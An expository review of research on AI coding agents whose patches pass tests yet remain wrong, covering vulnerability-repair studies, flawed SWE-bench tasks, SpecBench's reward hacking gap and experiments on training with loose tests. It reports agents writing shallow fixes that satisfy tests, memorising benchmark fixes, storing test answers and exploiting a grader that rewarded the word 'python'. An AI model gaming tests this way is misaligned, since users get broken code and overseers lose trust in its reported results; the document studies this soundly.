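Repairing the cause matters more in security work, because an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another to the same weakness. Developers who fix a vulnerability often add tests that reflect where its root cause lies. Yet Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that none of the recent automated systems for repairing vulnerabilities checked its patches against those tests. A system that checks only whether a known attack still works can't tell a patch that removes the weakness from one that only blocks that attack.

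### Six vulnerabilities with complex fixes

The largest of these experiments is in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by 1Password, which sells password managers and other security products. Its researchers chose six vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. Every complete fix needed changes in several files, functions or paths through the code. The vulnerabilities had been disclosed so recently that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

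The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability and used each prompt in three software environments. Some prompts gave correct information about the cause and the right fix, and some gave wrong information. With 20 attempts at every combination, the models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

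Of these patches, 26.0% were clean fixes, meaning they closed the vulnerability, added no new one and didn't materially change how the program behaved. Another 20.1% closed the vulnerability but also changed the program's behavior, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean.

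The average slightly understates what a well-informed user would get, because it includes attempts in which the prompt was misleading. Wrong guidance lowered the share of clean fixes to 15%. Carefully vetted guidance raised it to 31%, which still left more than two-thirds of the patches defective.

According to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, the paper reports that the models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code. It also describes added checks that satisfied the tests without addressing the root cause. Repairs to the ordinary bugs above had the same two omissions.

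1Password called more than a third of the successful patches fragile, counting both the clean fixes and those that changed other behaviour. A fragile patch blocks the way to a dangerous operation instead of making the operation safe. In one of the six programs, a component would carry out instructions hidden in the text it received. Both models often responded by filtering suspicious characters out of the text first. A proper fix would replace the component with a restricted version that can't carry out harmful instructions. The filter may stop the attack described in the prompt, but a differently written input might get past it. *Off-by-1 Labs*, the page of 1Password's research unit, gives the share of robust fixes as 17%, about two-thirds of the clean ones.

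Critics soon questioned how the researchers had graded the patches. The most detailed objections are in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a blog post that is openly hostile to the company but takes its figures from the research paper. The two models being tested also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

The graders' reference for the Linux vulnerability also contained a small error. It was a fix by the Linux maintainers, who corrected the error in the next commit. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of the 783 Linux patches had the same error, and the graders caught 24 of them. On the Chrome vulnerability, roughly 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these.

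Both mistakes inflate the share of clean fixes, so the models probably did worse on those two vulnerabilities than the published figures. The graders disagreed with human reviewers a third of the time, so they may also have rejected sound patches on the other four. The 26.0% figure is therefore rough. The observation that models close one route and leave another open depends less on the exact grades. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches for others to inspect.

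Another criticism is that the study's set-up limited the models. The researchers used default tool settings and cost limits, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Opus 4.8 at high effort. An average attempt, including validation, cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. 1Password issued updates on October 26, 2026, without the involvement of Keith Hoodlet, one of the paper's original authors. In its account of the study, the company now acknowledges feedback that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and it names stronger verification as the next thing to test. CyberScoop points out that the study also left out stronger existing models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

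1Password has a commercial interest in the result. Its research unit's page shows the main percentages and the advice that AI patches need expert review just above links to the company's product demonstrations. That is a reason to check the grading closely, which the released patches make possible, but not to dismiss the findings.

The study also has no human baseline, because programmers weren't given the same six vulnerabilities to repair under the same conditions. Li and Paxson's 7% can't be used as one, because 1Password chose these cases for their difficulty. In at least the Linux case, the maintainers' own first attempt needed a correction.

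## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A benchmark accepts a wrong patch when its tests never run the faulty code, or run it without checking the result closely enough. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from Django. The task was to make Django pass a password to the PostgreSQL command-line program through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The benchmark's test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so it accepted 25 agent patches that leave out the conversion and fail when the password is configured as a number.

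Researchers look for these patches by running more of the project's own tests, by comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the reference patch, and by writing new tests.

### Running the rest of the project's tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu, in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), took 877 patches that had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and also ran them against the test files that SWE-bench leaves out. The patches came from three leading tools of the time. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed any test that the reference patch passed, ignoring tests of coding style. To rule out tests that fail at random, they repeated the deciding tests 20 times on the reference patch.

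In the extra tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In one Django task, an agent had to encode session data in an older format. Its patch passed the benchmark but failed an existing test of the function that decodes that format, apparently because the encoding and decoding no longer matched.

This method finds regressions well but is poor at finding incomplete fixes. A project's older tests check for what the program did before the repair, so they rarely fail when a patch leaves old behaviour in place. In the invented shop, an old test of the export might catch patch C, which broke the format. Patches A and B would probably pass every old test, because the refunds and stored totals they don't fix are no worse than before.

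### Comparing behaviour with the reference patch

Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, a tool that gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The tool records which functions lead to the changed code when the project's tests run, and selects up to ten that are close to the change as targets for new tests. It keeps a new test only if the test passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

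PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. Running all the developers' tests would have missed more than 80% of these.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify which behaviour was correct. One undecided case comes from matplotlib, a plotting library, where saving a figure to a file caused a crash. The agent's patch discards the figure's drawing surface when saving and doesn't restore it when reloading. The developers' patch makes the surface available again after reloading, but the issue doesn't require that.

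Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 caused regressions, 6 were partial fixes, 3 made unrelated changes, and 2 contained plain coding errors. Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six points. They count none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the estimate is more likely too low than too high.

The agents in the sample also seem to have made unneeded changes more often than they left out needed ones. Extra changes in the agent's patch explained 21 of the 77 differences, while missing changes explained 4. In one of those 4, the developers changed two matplotlib functions to prevent a warning and the agent changed only one.

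But the comparison probably undercounts omissions. Wang and colleagues recorded a missing change only when the agent had left out a whole behaviour. If the agent had made the change for too few inputs, they would have counted its patch as a different version of the same change. PatchDiff tests only functions that the project's own tests call directly, so it also can't find omissions in code that those tests never reach.

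### Writing tests aimed at the gap

*UTBoost* (2025), an early attempt to add tests, found 36 tasks in SWE-bench whose tests were too weak. Its new tests rejected 15.7% of 584 patches in SWE-bench Verified. But the percentage depends heavily on which patches are counted. When Yu and colleagues applied the same tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, the tests rejected only 105, or about 1%.

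In Yu and colleagues' own method, GPT-5 first reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, then writes more tests. A second prompt loosens any test that depends on exactly how the developers wrote their fix. A program then traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test runs yet.

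A test can run a line without detecting an error in it, as the Django password example shows. A model therefore writes deliberately wrong versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the reference. GPT-5 then writes a new test for every wrong version that passes, and loosens any test that rejects a version equivalent to the reference.

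The resulting tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Most of the effect came from the simplest step, GPT-5's first batch of tests, which lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, compared with 14.6 for the full method.

The new tests had errors too. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 with tests that required details of the developers' own solution. They corrected those tests before computing the 19.8%. If they had dropped those 53 tasks instead, the remaining tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

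Yu and colleagues manually sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case and overlooked others. They suggest that training on test results encourages such shallow repairs. But they didn't compare models trained in different ways, and human programmers also write fixes that cover only the main case.

The tests for harder tasks are no better. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on the easier benchmark. Even the stronger tests would probably miss the shop's old totals and its broken export, because the tracing doesn't go beyond the changed function or class. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be higher than a fifth.

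### Correct patches that fail

Tests also reject correct patches, so a benchmark score can be too low as well as too high. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 looked mainly for this error. It covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Besides the tests that require an unstated name, 18.8% of these tasks had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention.

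One such task describes a single bug in a function of SymPy, an algebra library. Its tests come from a pull request that fixed three bugs in that function, so models often fixed only the described bug and failed. This could be called an unfair test or a missed consequence, since a programmer who examined the function thoroughly might have found the other two bugs.

Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, its audit can't show how many wrong patches pass. But it did find another reason to distrust high scores, which is that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentions that Django 4.1 introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests require but the issue doesn't explicitly request. OpenAI stopped reporting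 scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Scores on the old benchmark kept rising. Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, now archived, with 97% on September 1, 2026. That score means it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found flawed. It may have guessed some of the unstated details from each project's conventions, but it is at least as likely that it had memorized the published fixes.

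In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as well. Agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers had judged 249 broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests are hard to spot because a reviewer has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass. When a test is too strict, the reviewer has a rejected patch to examine.

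*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two language models to identify tasks whose tests require details that the task description doesn't specify, then had a model relax those tests. On these tasks, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed the relaxed ones. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since looser tests can also miss errors.

### SWE-Bench Pro after repair

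*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough overhaul. Automated audits flagged suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
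| The instruction contradicts the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
| The grading software or test environment is faulty | Correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Incomplete patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Engineers could fix a task with an unstated requirement by adding a sentence to the instruction. Tasks with weak tests needed new ones, which the engineers didn't write, so they discarded almost all of those tasks. In one, the developers had added a cache (a store of recently used results), but the tests covered only what happens when the cache fails, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

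The repaired tasks are now almost too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of them (99.4%). Eleven systems solve between 87.2% and 99.4% of the full set, and between 52.9% and 98.0% of the 51 hardest tasks. Part of the rise in scores comes from clearer instructions. Dan and colleagues describe a task about listing the applications on a Mac, where the hidden test required the name "Sample" but agents reported "Sample.app". No earlier run had passed it, but all five systems tested passed once the instruction mentioned dropping the ending.

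Agents that score 99.4% may still miss consequences of a change, because the instruction gives them much of the list of required changes. Dan and colleagues required it to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, which makes the grading fair. The user of a real program often reports one symptom and leaves the programmer to find the rest.

The team's final check was also limited, confirming only that the reference patch passes every task and that an empty patch fails every task. Only the audit for untested changes guards against a half-finished patch passing, and that audit was done by reading, without running any such patches.

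### A benchmark built around the gap

Agents on SWE-bench never see the tests that grade them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can run some of the tests while they work. Each of the 30 tasks asks for a whole program. The smallest is a reader for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

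For each task, the agent receives a written specification, skeleton code and an average of 59 tests, which check features one at a time. About 93 more tests per task are hidden from the agent and combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may check all three in one query. The specification includes a warning that people will use the features together, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

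For a finished program $c$, Zhao and colleagues subtract the share of hidden tests it passes from the share of shown tests it passes:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{shown}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c)$$

The reward hacking gap, $\Delta$, is the percentage of shown tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. One database written by an agent passed all of its shown tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each kind of query, with no shared record of which columns existed, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

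Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and chose which version to continue from. Nearly all the models scored close to perfect on the tests they were shown, but their scores on hidden tests varied widely. In a comparison of three ways of running the outer program, Claude Code's scores on the shown and hidden tests differed by 43 to 48 points.

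Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, the fit accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps, but none reached zero.

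### Reward hacking or lack of ability

A large gap counts as reward hacking almost by definition if the term means only scoring well without doing the task. But the gap doesn't show that the tests made the agent stop early, because an agent that tried and failed to build the whole program would also pass the easy tests and fail the hard ones.

Occasional mistakes alone can create a large gap between the share of tests an agent passes and the share of products it gets completely right. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents build 17 web products through a series of feature requests, and a product passes only if it passes every one of its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their products worked completely. The benchmark has 544 plans, an average of 32 per product, so a model with an independent 2% chance of failing each plan would build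 a fully working product only about 52% of the time.

Catasta also found that the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family, and Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. We would expect both results if lack of ability were the main obstacle, but newer and stronger models may also have been trained differently.

The gap between the two kinds of test persisted as the agents did further work, and in several set-ups it grew. Zhao and colleagues argue that the agents therefore needed more than extra time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a program that does nothing passes no tests of either kind and starts with a gap of zero, so the gap will usually widen as an agent gets the simple features working first.

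In their most useful experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed which tests the agents could see. Showing agents tests of feature combinations should close the gap if they can combine features but have no reason to, and should help little if they lack the ability. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task (a compiler translates a program into machine instructions), and barely moved on several others. They conclude that richer tests help agents that can combine features but have been given no reason to, and can widen the gap where the combinations are hard.

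The database result supports the reward hacking interpretation only modestly. That task has 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about nine points in a single run. The gap between the shown and hidden scores can also shrink because harder shown tests lower the shown score, even if the program is no better. The change in the hidden score alone would be a cleaner measure.

SpecBench's reference programs pass every test, so the hidden tests are achievable, but they may still be harder than the shown ones. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, uses a stricter comparison. On a task about designing concrete buildings, it measures how much agents' scores drop from the development cases to the hidden ones, then subtracts the drop for the best-known designs. The agents' drop was larger by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale, and about half of that excess was associated with the size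 of the buildings.

Agents sometimes cheat, for instance by storing the answers to the tests they can see, but Zhao and colleagues found this rare compared with features that don't work together. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a language model that read the agents' work detected clear cases of such cheating well, and hidden tests improved detection very little.

The best evidence that agents leave out what the tests don't check comes from a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The 186,000-line compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, which was its target during development. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on SpecBench's compiler tests. It passed 97.8% of the tests that agents normally see and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nobody had used SpecBench to develop the compiler, but 150 of the hidden tests come from the same collection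 of C programs.

The compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combine features in valid programs. Nearly all its failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. It accepted a call that passes three values to a function that takes two, and a `break` statement outside any loop. The 900 programs check only that valid code runs correctly, not that invalid code produces an error.

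Lack of ability is a poor explanation for the omission, because counting the values in a function call is much easier than compiling the function. The omission matches the gap in the tests almost exactly, but it could also have come from the developers' priorities, since someone building a first compiler may reasonably want valid programs to work before worrying about error messages. Nobody built a second version with tests for invalid code to see whether the omission disappeared.

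The case also shows that SpecBench's hidden tests check requirements the shown tests leave out, as well as combinations of features the shown tests cover. Of the 299 hidden compiler tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, while the 46 shown tests cover ordinary language features. An agent would have had to learn from the specification that error checking was needed.

Agents often miss a requirement even when they have the necessary information. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend a program over several stages, each with its own specification. The paper examines 60 failed stages and identifies the first expectation that each program didn't meet. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations outright and implied another 12, while the remaining 14 followed from the code the agent had started with. The agents' own tests were little help in detecting failures, because passing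 them barely predicted passing the hidden tests.

Passing the tests can also remove an agent's only reason to look further. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that 5.6% to 18.8% of small programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. In one set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could revise its programs after seeing the test results. All 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, and five failed the hidden tests. More rounds of feedback wouldn't have helped, because there were no visible test failures to report.

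*OWE-Bench* traced failures to a similar lack of checking. In five of the seven tasks where development scores were least reliable for identifying the best attempt, the main failure was that the agent never tested its work on cases like the hidden ones. One agent stopped about an hour early because it believed there was little left to gain, but it hadn't tried larger and less familiar workloads.

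These agents had already been trained, and the experiments did not train them further. An agent can stop working once its patch passes the tests it was given because those tests are its best evidence of what the user wants, whether or not rewards during training taught it to stop there.

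## What training on test results teaches

An old argument from economics predicts that rewarding an agent for passing tests would teach it to stop there. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom describe a worker who does two kinds of work, only one of which the employer can measure. In a simplified version of their model, the employer pays a bonus $b$ for each hour of measured work. The worker then chooses hours of measured work $t_1$ and unmeasured work $t_2$ to maximise

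$$b\,t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where $C$ is what the total effort costs the worker. Moving an hour from unmeasured to measured work costs nothing and earns $b$, so even a small bonus draws all the effort to the measured work. Without a bonus, someone who doesn't mind working a moderate amount might do some of each. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who badly needs the unmeasured work may do best to pay a fixed wage. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead them to neglect curiosity and writing for the basic skills on the test.

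The argument holds only if the two kinds of work compete for time. In the invented shop, correcting the shared rounding function takes little more effort than adding a special case to the invoice page, and it repairs four other outputs. An agent rewarded only for the invoice page might therefore still make most of the repair. Recomputing the stored totals is separate work, so if the argument is right, the agent would neglect it.

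Unlike a bonus, training makes rewarded behaviour more likely whether or not the model was trying to earn the reward, and it can reinforce only what the model does in its attempts.

### How a group of attempts becomes an update

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

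$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with the standard pass/fail reward. Training this way raised one open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.0% to 70.4%, so agents do learn something useful from a pass/fail reward.

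Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the invoice bug. Four resemble patch A, which corrects only the invoice page. Two resemble patch B, which corrects all five outputs but leaves the stored totals wrong. The other two fail the tests. The table compares a pass/fail reward based on the shop's two tests with a reward equal to the share of the six required changes each patch makes.

| Attempts | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Share of the six changes | Advantage |
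|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four like patch A | 1 | +0.58 | 1/6 | −0.39 |
| Two like patch B | 1 | +0.58 | 5/6 | +1.69 |
| Two failures | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.91 |

Under the pass/fail reward, the group's average is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 0.433, so A and B each get (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or +0.58. Under the second reward, the average is 0.292 and the standard deviation is 0.320. Patch A is now below average, so training makes it less likely.

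Training may still favor A over B when their advantages are equal. In the simplest mathematical version of this training, the model has one score for each kind of patch and picks kinds with higher scores more often. An update changes each score in proportion to how often that kind appeared, multiplied by its advantage. A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 and B's by 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.14, so A's lead grows. In this simplified version, training could make an agent stop earlier even if a fuller repair earned just as much, provided the narrow repair was more common to begin with. Real language models don't follow this calculation exactly, because an update that encourages one kind of patch also affects the others.

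The effect is stronger if a fuller repair is also more likely to break something. If patches like B break a pass-to-pass test one time in ten and patches like A never do, B's average reward is 0.9 and A's is 1. Under the share-of-changes reward, B would average 0.75 and A 0.17, even if a broken test reduced the reward to zero.

If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent that always writes patch A or B can therefore learn nothing more from the shop's tests, even though neither patch completes the repair.

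Better tests alone wouldn't solve this. If the shop tested all eight required consequences but still rewarded only a perfect score, all eight attempts would get zero reward. The model would learn nothing until an attempt happened to get everything right.

### What the tests in a training set reward

SWE-Gym is a public collection of 2,438 repair tasks for training agents. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited its tests with two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models read each check in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged any that might reject a correct fix. When either model flagged one, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it.

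The auditing models judged 2,001 tasks, and 55% of these had a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged checks without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code determined what the check required.

One such task comes from moto, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud services so developers can test their code. According to the issue, removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error, but the test also requires exact wording for the message, which the issue doesn't give. The base model (the model before this training) failed all eight attempts. When the auditors added the wording to the issue, it passed seven of eight.

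Tests that wrongly rejected fixes were most common in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the base model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but this removes few of the errors that affect training, because a faulty test has no effect on the model when every attempt earns zero. About a fifth of all the groups of attempts the model could learn from came from tasks that had a faulty test but that it sometimes solved.

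In one of those tasks, the issue asked pandas, a data-analysis library, to warn users about an outdated feature. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two used the developers' exact sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. Training on that group teaches the model to reproduce the developers' wording.

The audit also looked for wrong patches that pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different passing patches that the base model had written for the audited tasks. They confirmed that 26.1% were wrong and couldn't tell whether another 37.3% were. The wrong patches appeared at every level of difficulty, and 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch had at least one wrong patch.

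A patch was confirmed as wrong only if both auditing models called it incorrect and a script gave the same result on the original program and the reference patch but a different result on the agent's patch. Even so, when two of the researchers checked 15 patches that met both conditions, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

This rule finds regressions but misses incomplete fixes. In the shop, patch A leaves a refund at ¥1,098.90, as the original program did, while the reference patch gives ¥1,099. The refund can't count against patch A because the original and the reference disagree. For an order of exactly ¥1,000, however, the original program and the reference patch both export 1000.00, while patch C exports 1000, so the script would catch it. The 26.1% could therefore include patches like C, but none like A or B.

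Running a repair alongside the correct fix and comparing the results can reveal that the repair is incomplete. Rajan (2026) did this for 873 repairs in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The repairs came from an earlier project, whose developers had trained an agent to imitate recorded repairs that had passed the tests. Of the 873, 19.4% gave a different answer from the correct fix on a case the issue describes. A model that reviewed the differences classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes and most of the other differences as harmless. One of the wrong fixes loads only part of the list of programming languages the software should recognise.

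The 6.9% is uncertain because only AI models reviewed the patches. It also leaves out most unreported consequences, since Rajan counted only cases that the issue describes. The shop owner's report mentioned only one invoice, so the count would probably exclude refunds and stored totals.

### Training on corrected tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether correcting the tasks produces better agents. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets had nearly the same difficulty and shared 314 tasks. The table shows the average share of held-out tasks the trained models solved.

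| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without those the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks beat training on the originals by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but on the average of the two scores, every run on the audited tasks improved more than every run on the originals. Dropping the tasks the model never solved gave no such gain.

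The comparison provides little evidence about incomplete repairs. The audited set differs from the original mainly because Zhang and colleagues removed tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, so the gain comes from better treatment of correct patches. Some of the removed tests may even have encouraged fuller repairs, because about half of the verdicts against tests involved behaviour that the issue hadn't asked for, which can include consequences the user didn't mention.

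In another moto task, the issue asked for one long list to be split into pages, but the test required the same change to a second, similar list. In 30 of 40 attempts, the model did what the issue asked and received no reward. The only rewarded attempt had gone beyond the request. The auditors removed the task because an agent couldn't tell from the issue that the second list had to change too. Removing it was fair to the agent, but the test had rewarded checking whether similar code needed the same change.

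The two auditing models disagreed about a task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library. The issue describes a conversion that mishandles arrays with no dimensions, gives the cause and uses a plain integer as the example. The test checks both an array and an integer. One model judged the integer to be outside the request, while the other judged that a fix had to handle integers to resolve the issue. The task was dropped after an attempt to repair its description. Dropping such tasks can make a training set fairer, but it can also reduce the reward for finding unstated consequences.

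### Training with stronger tests

The last row of the table comes closer to testing whether loose tests cause bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 audited tasks. The tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. The model's scores on the two benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

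On the 143 tasks, the model trained with the new tests earned about 13 points less reward. Some drop was inevitable, because the new tests reject patches that the old ones accept. Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from a model trained without them, to see whether training with the new tests had also changed the model's behaviour. The reward for those patches fell by about as much. In the two pairs of runs they compared, training with the new tests raised the model's pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points.

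The new tests might have made so little difference for several reasons. More than half of the wrong patches in the sample came from tasks without new tests. Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if it accepted another passing patch that hadn't been confirmed wrong, so a task on which every passing patch was wrong got no new test. Those were the tasks where the old reward was most misleading. The benchmarks also accept many wrong patches, so a model could have improved without scoring higher. And the new tests target regressions, so they couldn't have taught the model much about finishing a repair.

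In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger intervention and found a gain. They checked the tests for 17,861 training tasks by having a model write plausible but wrong patches from the issue alone. On 5,351 tasks (30%), at least one wrong patch earned full reward. They strengthened the tests on most of these tasks, adding only checks that followed from the issue or from the program's established behaviour. Such checks can catch incomplete fixes as well as regressions.

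Two copies of Qwen3.5-4B were trained on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the stronger ones. After 200 training steps, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a held-out set from SWE-benchVerified. The other model scored no higher than 55.5% at any evaluation through step 350. The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every step where both were evaluated.

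This is the best evidence that loose tests make training worse, though each version was trained only once. In the SWE-Gym experiment, three runs on the same original tasks ranged from 58.1% to 62.3% on a similar benchmark, so luck could account for some of the 3.6-point difference.

It is also unclear what the model learned from the stronger tests. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once all eight attempts had passed. By step 250, this rule had removed 40.9% of the tasks for the model trained with the original tests and 29.0% for the model trained with the stronger ones. Loose tests had therefore ended practice on some tasks before the model could really solve them. The stronger tests may have made the model more inclined to look for missing changes, or they may only have given it more practice, and the benchmark score can't distinguish between the two.

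Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison on much simpler tasks. These were short Python exercises, each with about three original tests and about a hundred extra ones generated by a program. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises, basing the reward on the original tests in five runs and on the extra tests in another five. Zhang then graded both versions on new exercises with the extra tests, which avoids the SWE-Gym experiment's problem of judging the result with loose tests.

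The model trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points. Of 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the loose tests but failed the extra ones, Zhang judged just under half to be wrong and attributed most of the other failures to faulty tests or unfair inputs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extra tests.

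Yet the share of such programs among those rewarded didn't rise during training. When Zhang sampled the model before training, its accepted programs already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave similar results, and the share didn't grow in runs twice as long either, though for one model the experiment could have missed a modest rise. Zhang interprets this to mean that loose tests let through mistakes the models were already making and didn't teach them new ones.

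This evidence counts against the idea that loose tests automatically make a model worse. But most passing programs in the experiment were correct, so if training favours the more common kind of answer, that would usually have helped. The exercises also had no other callers, stored data or documents to update, so they can test whether a model's code misses some inputs, but not whether the model leaves the rest of a program unrepaired.

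Training can go much worse when the grading errors follow a pattern, though not every pattern does lasting harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the grading. When the grader consistently rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid it and eventually did about as well as with correct grading. Moderate random errors also mostly just slowed learning.

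Graders that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. In one version, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Since almost every attempt then earned the reward, the models had little to learn from, and their accuracy levelled off below what correct grading achieved. In another, the grader accepted any response containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

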